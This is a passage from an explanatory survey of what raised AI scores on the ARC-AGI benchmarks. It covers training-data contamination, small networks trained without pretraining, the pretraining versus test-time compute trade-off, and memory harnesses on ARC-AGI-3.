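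NVARC, the 2025 winner, built on the previous year's test-time training and added far more synthetic puzzles. According to the survey, the winners needed hundreds of thousands of them, while a person usually needs none. NVARC's $0.20 per puzzle is low partly because it excludes the cost of this preparation, which the team paid in advance. The big laboratories don't disclose how much, if anything, they spent on puzzle data, so the table may leave out a large part of what their scores cost.

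Small networks with no pretraining also reached respectable scores on ARC-AGI-1, which further weakens the claim that the puzzles required a large model.

### Had the models learned the test?

The most striking sign that ARC material had got into the training data came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles are stored as grids of digits, and people conventionally display each digit as a particular colour. ARC Prize's test prompt contains only the digits and doesn't mention ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning on one puzzle, Deep Think referred to a target that was "Green (3)" and a pattern that was "Magenta (6)", which are the standard ARC colours for those digits.

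Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data were represented in the model well enough for it to recognise the format from the shape of the input alone. This isn't surprising, since the public puzzles have been on the web since 2019. ARC Prize warned in 2024 that language models train on code from GitHub, a code-sharing site that contains solutions to the public puzzles and programs from past contests.

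ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles secret, which is the usual defence against contamination, but secrecy protects only against memorised answers. A reasoning model can still learn what ARC rules are typically like, such as which shapes count as objects and what tends to happen to them, and use that to narrow its search on a new puzzle. This is enough to raise the score if the hidden puzzles are similar to the public ones. Chollet and colleagues call this a new form of overfitting and believe it is happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they say they can't tell whether developers did it on purpose.

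In the simple model, such knowledge would raise p for most puzzles. The AI would propose sensible ARC rules first and need fewer attempts, which from the outside would look like better reasoning at a lower price. The fall in costs fits this explanation as well as any other.

Chollet and colleagues say they can't quantify the effect of contamination, and the survey can't separate it from real improvements in reasoning. The colour names are only weak evidence of the effect's size, because a model could pick them up from a few articles about ARC without learning anything useful about the rules. Familiarity with the puzzles also did little by itself for earlier models. Fine-tuning the small Llama 3 model on ARC puzzles raised its score from 5% to 9%, though a stronger model might gain more from the same data. Some of the semi-private puzzles could also have leaked, because ARC Prize has sent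 them to commercial companies' servers every time it tested those companies' models.

*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that solves a puzzle has understood its rule, using small programs that generate new grids following the same rule. It started with 20 public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed five different checks, one of which was to define the rule as a program. It then repeated the checks with more grids and required the model to pass every time. The model's success rate, averaged over the puzzles, fell to 70%. The failures came from the checks where the model had to apply or extend the rule itself, since programs that had passed at first still passed after as many as 10,000 further grids.

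The sample is small, and requiring a model to pass every time can only lower its score. The puzzles were also among those most likely to have been in GPT-5.4's training data, which should have made them easier. The result fits the way harnesses raise scores. A model may write a rule correctly but still make mistakes when applying it cell by cell, and running the rule as a program avoids those mistakes.

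## Can either driver work without the other?

Most of the leading ARC systems combine a pretrained language model with a lot of computation per puzzle, so their scores can't show whether both are necessary. Researchers can test this by removing one. Pretraining is easier to remove, because networks small enough to train from scratch on a few graphics cards still solve a fair share of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

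### Training on a single puzzle

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a model with 76,000 parameters. GPT-3 has about 2.3 million times as many. CompressARC is not pretrained. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights, trains for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card using only that puzzle, and submits two answers. It solves 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the public training puzzles.

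A network with no experience of other puzzles needs a criterion for choosing an answer grid, and Liao and Gu use brevity. A computer program that prints the whole puzzle, including an answer grid, could list every cell, but it would be long and its answer could be anything. A program that contains the puzzle's rule can be much shorter, because it computes the output grids instead of listing them, and its answer will follow that rule. The shortest program is therefore likely to print the right answer. Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle.

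Nobody can search through all short programs, so CompressARC searches over the settings of one small network. The network turns a block of random numbers, z, into a full set of grids for the puzzle, including the missing answer. Training adjusts both the weights and the distribution that z comes from (a normal distribution with mean μ and variance Σ) to make this total as small as possible:

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(network's grids, known grids)

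The first term measures how much information z carries about the puzzle, and it is zero when z is noise. The second measures how much information is needed to correct the network's mistakes on the grids the puzzle supplies. The formula leaves out the answer grid, so it doesn't constrain what the network puts there. In practice, the network fills in the answer the same way it fills in the grids it has learned to describe briefly.

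In one training puzzle, light blue lines divide each grid into boxes, and the solver has to colour each box by its position (red at the top, blue at the bottom, and so on). After 50 training steps, the network had copied the light blue lines into its answer. After 200, it was drawing blobs of colour that stopped at the lines, and after 350, the boxes on the four sides had the right colours. At the end, Liao and Gu found that z held the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is much the same information a person would give when explaining the puzzle.

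Since CompressARC does all its learning after it receives the puzzle, its scores over time show how performance scales with test-time compute alone. The last column counts a puzzle as solved if the correct grid is among the network's 1,000 highest-ranked guesses.

| Training steps | Time per puzzle | Evaluation puzzles solved, 2 guesses | Solved, 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.25% | 3.00% |
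| 200 | 2 minutes | 6.00% | 12.25% |
| 500 | 5 minutes | 15.00% | 21.50% |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 19.25% | 28.75% |
| 2,000 | 21 minutes | 20.00% | 33.75% |

With two guesses, the score levels off after about 1,000 steps. The network keeps finding correct answers to more puzzles after that, but it doesn't rank them high enough to submit.

CompressARC uses no pretraining, but it depends on prior knowledge that its designers built in by hand. Its layers treat recoloured, rotated and mirrored versions of a puzzle alike. Some shift a pattern by one cell or carry a value across the grid in a straight line. Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to work out which layers would help, and they believe that individual layers give the network specific abilities. As a control, they trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, from scratch on the demonstration pairs of each puzzle. It solved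 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles.

The design and the preference for brevity must each account for some of the difference between 0.75% and 20%, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. The formula also leaves out the length of the weights, which outnumber the cells in almost any puzzle and so could in principle store the known grids outright. The built-in symmetries presumably make that harder.

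### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports a much higher score for the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). With 7 million parameters, it solved 44.6% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones. TRM simplifies an earlier network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which scored 40.3% and 5.0% with 27 million parameters.

TRM stores the input grid, a draft of the answer and a block of numbers that serves as working notes. It updates the notes six times, using all three, and then revises the draft once. Three of these cycles make a round, and TRM runs up to 16 rounds. During training, the system scores the draft after every round, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it has. This revision is test-time compute, even though TRM writes no words. A network with 27 million parameters that predicted the answer grid without revising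 it scored 21.0%.

Revising seems to matter less at test time than the design suggests. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) analyzed the copy of TRM that ARC Prize had published to verify its results. When they stopped the network after each cycle and recorded its answers, it scored 38.25% after the first cycle and 40.5% after the fourth. ARC Prize had found much the same with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Scoring the draft after every round of training raised that model's accuracy from 19% to 39%, but revising within each round accounted for only about three of those points.

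Voting contributed much more. TRM answers 1,000 recoloured, rotated or shifted versions of each puzzle, undoes the changes in its answers and submits the most common results. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that, with one try per puzzle, TRM scored 40.0% with voting and 29.25% without it.

They also found that replacing the puzzle's number with a blank or random one lowered TRM's score from 40% to 0%. During training, the network learns a separate list of numbers (an embedding) for each puzzle, which it looks up by the puzzle's number. When TRM answers, it receives only one input grid and the embedding, not the demonstration pairs, so the embedding is its only source for the rule. Without the right embedding, it has no more to go on than a person shown a test grid with no examples.

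TRM can learn a puzzle's embedding only by training on that puzzle's demonstrations. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it for about three days on four high-end graphics cards, using the public training puzzles, 160 similar puzzles from another set, and the demonstration pairs from the evaluation puzzles. Training on the evaluation demonstrations is allowed because they are part of the question. But it merges pretraining with test-time training, so their separate contributions can't be determined from the 44.6% score. TRM would also need more training before it could attempt a new puzzle.

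In Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison, TRM scores higher on ARC-AGI-1 than several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 (15.8%), o3-mini (34.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0%), with less than 0.01% of their parameters. The comparison favours TRM somewhat, because ARC Prize normally tests commercial models on hidden puzzles, while the answers to TRM's puzzles are public, so developers can tune a design against them. It is still good evidence that ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require a model with billions of parameters.

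### Varying pretraining and test-time training separately

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) trained two models, TRM and VARC, and separated pretraining from test-time training (*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*). VARC, the 18-million-parameter network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treats a puzzle as an image to convert into another image. It places each grid on a fixed canvas and processes it with a design borrowed from computer vision.

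In this study, the researchers pretrained the network on the 1,302 demonstration pairs from the 400 public training puzzles, with no outside data. The network then trained on each of the 400 evaluation puzzles separately, starting from the pretrained weights each time. Each budget set the number of variants of each puzzle (made by recolouring, rotating or mirroring it) and the total number of examples shown. For a puzzle with three demonstration pairs, the smaller test-time budget used 51 variants and showed each example 100 times, for a total of 3 × 51 × 100 = 15,300. The larger was about 20 times as big. The researchers tested every combination of five pretraining budgets and four test-time budgets, 20 per model. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved within two tries for three of the pretraining budgets.

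| Model and pretraining | 51 variants, small test-time budget | 51 variants, large budget | 1,001 variants, small budget | 1,001 variants, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARC, none | 26.1 | 34.4 | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| VARC, 40 million examples | 34.9 | 39.4 | 32.4 | 39.3 |
| VARC, 130 million examples | 34.3 | 40.0 | 33.1 | 36.8 |
| TRM, none | 2.4 | 10.4 | 1.9 | 19.6 |
| TRM, 40 million examples | 28.0 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
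| TRM, 130 million examples | 29.0 | 33.4 | 31.4 | 37.5 |

The larger test-time budget beat the smaller one in all 20 comparisons across the two models, by 2.6 to 19.4 points. Each combination was run once, and a score of 35% on 400 puzzles has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so many of the smaller differences between combinations could be due to chance. But chance is very unlikely to explain a gain in all 20 comparisons.

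Pretraining raised VARC's best score from 35.5% to 40.0% and TRM's from 19.6% to 37.5%. VARC can therefore learn a good deal from one puzzle at a time, while TRM mostly can't. The experiment doesn't explain why, because the two networks differ in size as well as design, and Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck warn against using the scores to rank the designs.

More pretraining didn't always help. Going from 40 million to 130 million examples raised TRM's score in all eight comparisons but VARC's in only four. Using 1,001 variants in pretraining instead of 51 lowered VARC's score every time. In three of VARC's 16 comparisons, a pretrained network did worse than one that started from random weights.

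The gains from pretraining and test-time training partly overlap. With 51 variants throughout, VARC gained 8.3 points from the larger test-time budget alone, 8.1 from pretraining alone on 130 million examples, and 13.9 from both. TRM's gains overlap more. With 1,001 variants at test time, it gained 17.8 points from test-time training alone, 29.5 from pretraining alone, and 35.6 from both. If each driver had needed the other, the combined gain would have been larger than the sum of the separate gains, but it was smaller for both models.

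That result applies to small networks trained on grid puzzles. It may not apply to a language model, where pretraining supplies knowledge of the world and reasoning uses that knowledge in new ways.

Both models scored higher in their original versions. VARC reached 54.5% as a single network after its developers also pretrained it on about 400,000 generated examples. That is 14.5 points above the best score in the controlled study, and most of the difference probably came from the generated examples, since pretraining on the official puzzles had added only 4.5 points.

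### What the small networks can't do

According to Liao and Gu, CompressARC can't count, repeat an operation many times, plan an agent's moves, or rotate, reflect or enlarge a shape. It also can't tell whether a shape is connected, and it can continue a pattern for a few cells but not across a whole grid. Several of these operations are among the most common in ARC puzzles, and adding one usually means designing another layer. Liao and Gu tried adding a layer for copying shapes, which worked on toy puzzles but not well enough on real ones.

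TRM learns its operations from data, so its designer doesn't have to add them one by one, but a trained copy handles only the kind of problem it was trained on. One version solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 examples, but the same design solved no mazes when it was trained on mazes. The version that did best on ARC puzzles solved 85.3% of the mazes but fewer of the Sudokus (74.7%). TRM also gives one fixed answer per input, so it can't offer alternatives when a question has several good answers.

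Making the network bigger didn't help either. On Sudoku, a four-layer TRM scored 79.5%, while a two-layer one using roughly the same amount of computation scored 87.4%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to overfitting, since 1,000 examples are too few for the larger network. A language model benefits from extra parameters because it has trillions of words to learn from.

The small networks also do much worse on harder puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC scored 4%, TRM 7.8% and VARC 8.3%. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's 5% was the leading open-source result when it came out. NVARC, the pretrained system that won the 2025 competition, scored 24%. None of the small networks could attempt the trophy sentence, because they were not trained on text.

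### Pretrained models without test-time compute

MindsAI's competition system gives a rough estimate of what happens when we remove the other driver. Two members of the team describe the system in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025). They started with LongT5, a pretrained language model, and trained it further on language tasks, code and large numbers of generated ARC puzzles. Training on code helped more than training on other language tasks. The model reads the whole puzzle as text and writes the answer grid directly, with no chain of thought. They also tried having it write a program first, but this did worse in early trials.

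The system then votes over altered copies of the puzzle, as TRM does. It also uses test-time training, for which it turns one of the puzzle's demonstration pairs into a test question with a known answer.

Cole and Osman report that voting multiplied the model's score on the private puzzles by about 2.6, and that test-time training multiplied it by another factor of about 3. They give the final system's score as 58%, though ARC Prize lists 55.5% as the best score in the 2024 competition. Dividing 58 by 2.6 and by 3 gives about 7% for the model with neither step. This estimate is rough because the gains may come from an earlier version of the system, but it is close to GPT-4o's 5% and GPT-4.5's 10.3%. Even after heavy practice on similar puzzles, a pretrained model that answered once solved very few new ones.

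MindsAI's model did well on ARC-AGI-1 without written reasoning, so the test doesn't strictly require a chain of thought. But every system that has done well on it has used a lot of computation after receiving the puzzle, whether for test-time training, voting, search or long reasoning.

For commercial models, the closest test is to turn the thinking mode off. ARC Prize's leaderboard separates "base LLMs", which answer once without extended reasoning, from reasoning systems, which it plots at several reasoning levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run either way. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored zero with thinking off and, according to Jolicoeur-Martineau's table, 0.7% with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens, a difference that is noise. On ARC-AGI-1, the same model scored 28.6% with that budget. Thinking can't make much difference until the puzzles are within reach of the underlying model. Similarly, o3's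 score on ARC-AGI-2 barely moved at higher effort.

A model's score with thinking turned off reflects more than pretraining scale. Turning thinking off doesn't change the model's weights, which have already been through reinforcement learning. That may have taught the model to do in one pass some of what it used to write out. The model may also have been trained on puzzles like those in the test. Either would raise the thinking-off score without any increase in pretraining scale. Training could also lower the score, because a model trained to think at length may answer badly when it can't.

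A model with reasoning "off" may also work through part of the puzzle in its visible reply, so the tester needs to check for this. Even a grid written with no explanation takes one pass through the network for each token, so a large grid takes far more computation than a one-letter answer.

ARC Prize's term "base LLM" adds to the confusion because, in most research, a base model is one that developers have pretrained but not yet fine-tuned. ARC Prize's base LLMs include GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, which are finished products. Isolating the effect of pretraining scale requires models that differ only in size, like OpenAI's eight sizes of GPT-3.

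Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models depend heavily on what they learned in pretraining. They say current AI can reliably automate a task if the pretraining text covers it well and the system can check its own answers, while human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way. CompressARC fits their argument fairly well, though it seems to be a counterexample, because its designers built the relevant knowledge into its layers and it fails where they didn't.

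### When thinking longer can replace training

Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, analyse a case simple enough to solve mathematically. A very small transformer sees a list of data points and has to work out the linear rule that produced them. In training, it gives its estimate of the rule at once. At test time, it writes a series of estimates, and each one corrects the last. For a long enough test prompt, the average error after k steps is at most about

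d × (1 + n / (1 + H))^(−2k)

Here d is the number of unknowns in the rule, n is the number of data points in each training prompt, and H measures the task's difficulty. H is large when some of the skills the task requires appear only faintly in the data.

Suppose H is 99. If the training prompts had 100 data points, the bracket equals 2, so each step divides the maximum error by four. With 41 data points, the bracket is about 1.41, so each step halves the maximum error. The model trained on 41-point prompts therefore needs twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. In this setting, longer thinking can make up for shorter training prompts at a rate we can calculate.

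Thinking longer can also make the answer worse. For any one skill, each step multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − λ/γ, where λ is how heavily the test task relies on the skill and γ is roughly how much of it the training tasks contained. If the two are equal, the error disappears almost at once. If λ is three times γ, the multiplier is −2, so the model overcorrects and the error doubles in size with every step.

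The analysis shows that the value of test-time compute can depend on training even in a very simple system. Language models are far more complicated, and their long reasoning can also fail for other reasons, such as distraction by irrelevant statements.

### Smaller models, trained for longer

Roberts, Cho and colleagues have studied the trade-off in real language models. They start from the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. A developer with a fixed training budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The rule is to use about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and it assumes that a model answers each question once. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that a small model with more test-time compute can beat a larger one, but they worked with existing models and didn't ask how developers should have trained them.

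Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) addressed this question in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, using 106 small language models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. By standard approximations, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and drawing k answers takes about 2Nk operations per output token. With a fixed test-time budget, a smaller model can therefore draw more answers.

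In one comparison, every model had 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations for training and 2 × 10⁹ per output token at test time. The best small model had 37 million parameters, so it could train on 2.56 × 10¹⁹ / (6 × 37 million), or about 115 billion tokens, and generate 2 × 10⁹ / (2 × 37 million), or 27 answers, at test time. The table compares its results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, with those of the best model that followed the Chinchilla rule.

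| | Small model, long training | Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 37 million | 455 million |
| Training tokens | 115 billion | 9.4 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 3,100 | about 21 |
| Answers per question | 27 | about 2 |
| Questions with at least one right answer | 49.9% | 27.3% |

If every question were equally hard, the small model would need a 2.5% chance of being right on each try to solve 49.9% of the questions in 27 tries. The larger model would need about 15% to solve 27.3% in two. The small model would therefore solve nearly twice as many questions despite being less than a fifth as accurate per try.

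The small, long-trained models won on all eight tests. On one of them, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects written by other language models, they scored 8.1% and the others scored 1.4%. They also won on the three tests where the researchers fine-tuned the models first. After fine-tuning, the ideal model was still smaller and longer-trained than the Chinchilla rule recommends, though by a little less. Developers already train well past the Chinchilla rule to make their models cheaper to run. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 290 tokens per parameter, and Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on about 890.

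These scores overstate what a user would get, because they count a question as solved if any of the answers is right. Someone or something still has to pick out the right one. On a two-choice question, a few random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer but would be worthless. Picking the right answer is hard even for grid puzzles, where a solver can check candidates against the demonstrations. In one of the pretrained TRM runs in the controlled study, the right grid was among the candidates for 50.4% of the puzzles but in the top two for only 33.4%.

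All 106 models were also tiny by current standards, and none of them wrote long chains of thought, so it isn't clear that the result holds for large reasoning models. Roberts and colleagues also treat the training and test-time budgets as separate limits. Their results show how to divide a training budget between model size and data, but not how much training a given amount of test-time compute would replace.

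In the controlled ARC study, VARC with no pretraining and the large test-time budget (51 variants) solved 34.4% of the puzzles and took 1,717 seconds per puzzle on one graphics card. With the smaller amount of pretraining and the small test-time budget, it solved 34.9% and took 112 seconds per puzzle. The pretraining took 86.5 hours of graphics-card time, once. Each puzzle then took 1,605 seconds less, or about 0.45 hours, so the total times broke even after about 194 puzzles. Someone with only 50 puzzles would have used less graphics-card time by skipping pretraining.

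TRM has no such break-even point at the budgets in the study. Without pretraining, its best score was 19.6%, at 1,374 seconds per puzzle. With 42 hours of pretraining, it scored 28.0% at 88 seconds per puzzle.

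## What raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, where the rules must be found by acting?

A solver of ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 has all the demonstration grids from the start and can study them for as long as it needs. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions. The solver can learn what the controls do and what counts as winning only by making moves. It therefore needs to remember what it has already tried, which mattered much less on the earlier puzzles.

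### The games

In the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes its last move, and then sees the result. Nothing changes between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The games use no numbers, letters or conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy enough that random moves sometimes finish it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers rejected any later level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

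ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, because ARC Prize believes models had learned the style of the earlier puzzles.

### Counting moves

For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the AI took with a human baseline and squares the ratio:

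level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A player who needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on a level. Needing ten times as many would earn 1%, but ARC Prize stops the AI at five times. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An AI that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and gets no further scores 6/15, or 40%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for slower levels in the same game.

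ARC-AGI-3 scores only a player's moves, so an AI can reason for an hour before pressing a key without lowering its score. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs, not how much computation it uses.

Squaring makes the scores harder to interpret. An AI that finishes every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, but so might an AI that matches people on most levels and fails the rest.

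The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true in the same limited sense as for ARC-AGI-2. The average tester does much worse than the baseline, because slower players lose credit and those who give up get nothing for the levels they didn't reach. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that average at 48% on the public games.

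### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The scores below are for the semi-private games. The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter both connect a model to the games but differ in what information the model can retain.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.20% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.40% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
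| By July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.4% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March scores come from the April revision of ARC Prize's paper, and the Astra scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both Astra scores were records, although Willison pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result at the time.

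Simple search led early on ARC-AGI-3, as it had on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize ran a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small image-processing network that learned which actions would change the screen. It tried as many actions as it could to improve its chances of hitting a winning combination. The commercial models of March 2026 scored below 1%, though on different games.

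With the adapter, Astra closed the test about six months after its release. At maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, but found that a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. With the Standard harness, Astra scored well below the human baseline, though above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

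### What the Standard harness forgets

According to OpenAI, the Standard harness discarded a model's hidden chain of thought after every move and kept only the game record and the visible replies. The model therefore lost any reasoning it had not written in a visible reply.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the limit allows about 42 grids. One level of a public game takes people about 50 moves, so a model that took as many would have lost the record of the level's start before finishing it.

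In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two changes. Sol kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation grew too long, a process called compaction summarised it so that Sol could continue from the summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI reported no separate scores for the two changes, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

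ARC Prize ran a similar comparison on the hidden games when Astra came out. Its Provider Adapter uses the same two features. The costs are for a whole run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
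| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Each row compares one model with itself on the same games at the same effort setting, so its training alone can't explain the gap. The runs differ in how the system stores and recalls the model's earlier work. At high effort, that difference raised the score by 45 points.

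Across the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter also cut token use by 49% and made runs about 3.7 times faster. Poetiq's harness had raised scores on ARC-AGI-2 by using far more computation on each puzzle. On ARC-AGI-3, the score rose while computation fell, so the gain came from wasting less computation rather than adding more.

Without the adapter, increasing Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum raised its Standard score by 45 points. With the adapter, the same change added 0.6 points, but every adapter score is so close to the ceiling that this is weak evidence about the value of reasoning on harder games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning off in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

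The rows with reasoning off also help separate the effects of the adapter's two features. If that setting produces no private reasoning, there was none to preserve, and the 61-point gain must come mostly from better handling of the long game record. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with reasoning off than on low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but a model with reasoning off may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort may do it in private reasoning, which is then lost.

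### The dispute over what counts

When ARC Prize launched the test, it excluded scores from special harnesses from its official leaderboard because a harness can contain its designers' understanding of the games. Its main evidence came from a harness built by Duke University researchers who had worked with three of the public games. In a variant of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

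OpenAI objected that even a plain harness involves design choices, and that this one cut its models off from the memory they have in ordinary use. The Duke example doesn't rebut this objection, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no advice about games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. The human testers also remembered their own thoughts between moves, so in this respect the adapter is closer to the conditions under which ARC Prize measured the human baseline.

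ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. It still thinks that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes, and it compares companies using the Standard harness because that harness is the same for everyone. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that Astra's top score relied on a proprietary layer that rival developers can't use. This is a good reason not to rank Astra's 99.9% against other companies' Standard scores, but a weaker reason to doubt that Astra learned the games, since the adapter gave it no information about them beyond what it had already seen and thought. Many reports, including one that TNW admits to publishing, compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

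Some outside teams report equally high scores. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 running in the team's own harness. The model's official score is 30.16%. ARC Prize hasn't released its hidden games, so the team presumably used the public ones. Scores on the public games are weak evidence, because a harness designer can study the games first. To make this point, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions.

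Adding memory doesn't guarantee a high score either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 5.2% on the public games for OpenClaw, a harness with tools for memory and running code, and 38.1% for a system of six cooperating agents that cost $18,000 to run. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one entrant in the 2026 competition found that tests on the public games didn't reliably predict results on the hidden ones. That entrant's best run had all the added components turned off.

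A commercial test suggests that much of the difficulty lies in discovering the rules. In Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade*, the small model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 by itself and 96.42 when it started with notes from GPT-5.6. If those notes described the same games, the second score doesn't measure discovery, but it still fits ARC Prize's finding that playing well is the easy part once a model knows the rules.

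### What changed in the models

Memory management explains only part of the rise in scores. On the same Standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 0.4% to 7.8% to 62.7%, and Anthropic's from 0.50% to 30.16%. Astra's 99.9% is 92 points above Sol's 7.8%. If we change the model first and the harness second, the model accounts for 55 of those points and the adapter for 37. The opposite order would require Sol's adapter score on the hidden games, which is probably no higher than its 38.3% on the easier public games. That would leave at least 60 points for the model, so the newer model accounts for more than half of the rise in either order.

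Part of that improvement may also come from memory. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote unusually precise notes for itself in a shorthand it made up for each game. One line records the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west. Other models had written similar notes, but Astra's contained more information. Since the Standard harness keeps only such notes, a model that writes better ones will score higher. In a separate trial where it could run code, Astra wrote programs for one game, first to find a way through a maze and later to predict the movements of patrols.

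The developers haven't shown what produced these abilities. ARC Prize's analysis covers how Astra plays, not how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI's account of the two settings gives no model sizes and doesn't mention whether its models were trained on similar games. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt calls the model a "step change" in how efficiently it learns new environments, without explaining what caused the improvement. The model card for Google's newest model mentions only the usual data sources and typical methods, according to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

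Training by trial and error is a plausible cause of the higher scores, because finishing a level can serve as the reward. A developer could generate thousands of small games and reinforce whatever play succeeds. ARC Prize foresaw this and calls it domain-specific overfitting, meaning preparation for this kind of game that improves nothing else. To guard against it, ARC Prize makes the hidden games unlike the public ones. That should work against a model that has learned a few particular mechanics. It would work less well against a model that has practised on a very wide range of games, but such a model would have learned to explore unfamiliar games in general, which is close to what the test is meant to measure.

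Bigger pretraining could have helped too, but no published comparison varies only pretraining scale. OpenAI's other evidence suggests Sol had some of the ability before its scores reflected it. Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots and won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

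## Which remaining gaps would more pretraining close by itself?

The commonsense sets and the grid puzzles suggest that pretraining closes the gap when models can recall the answers in one step from knowledge that many people have written down. Test-time compute seems to close it when solvers must apply unfamiliar rules over several steps and can check the result. This rule was made to fit the outcomes of a handful of tests, so it needs to be tried on others.

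The rule resembles the two conditions Chollet and colleagues set for reliable automation. The pretraining text must cover the task, and the system must be able to check its answers. As evidence they cite ARC-AGI-2, a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at a 2025 programming contest.

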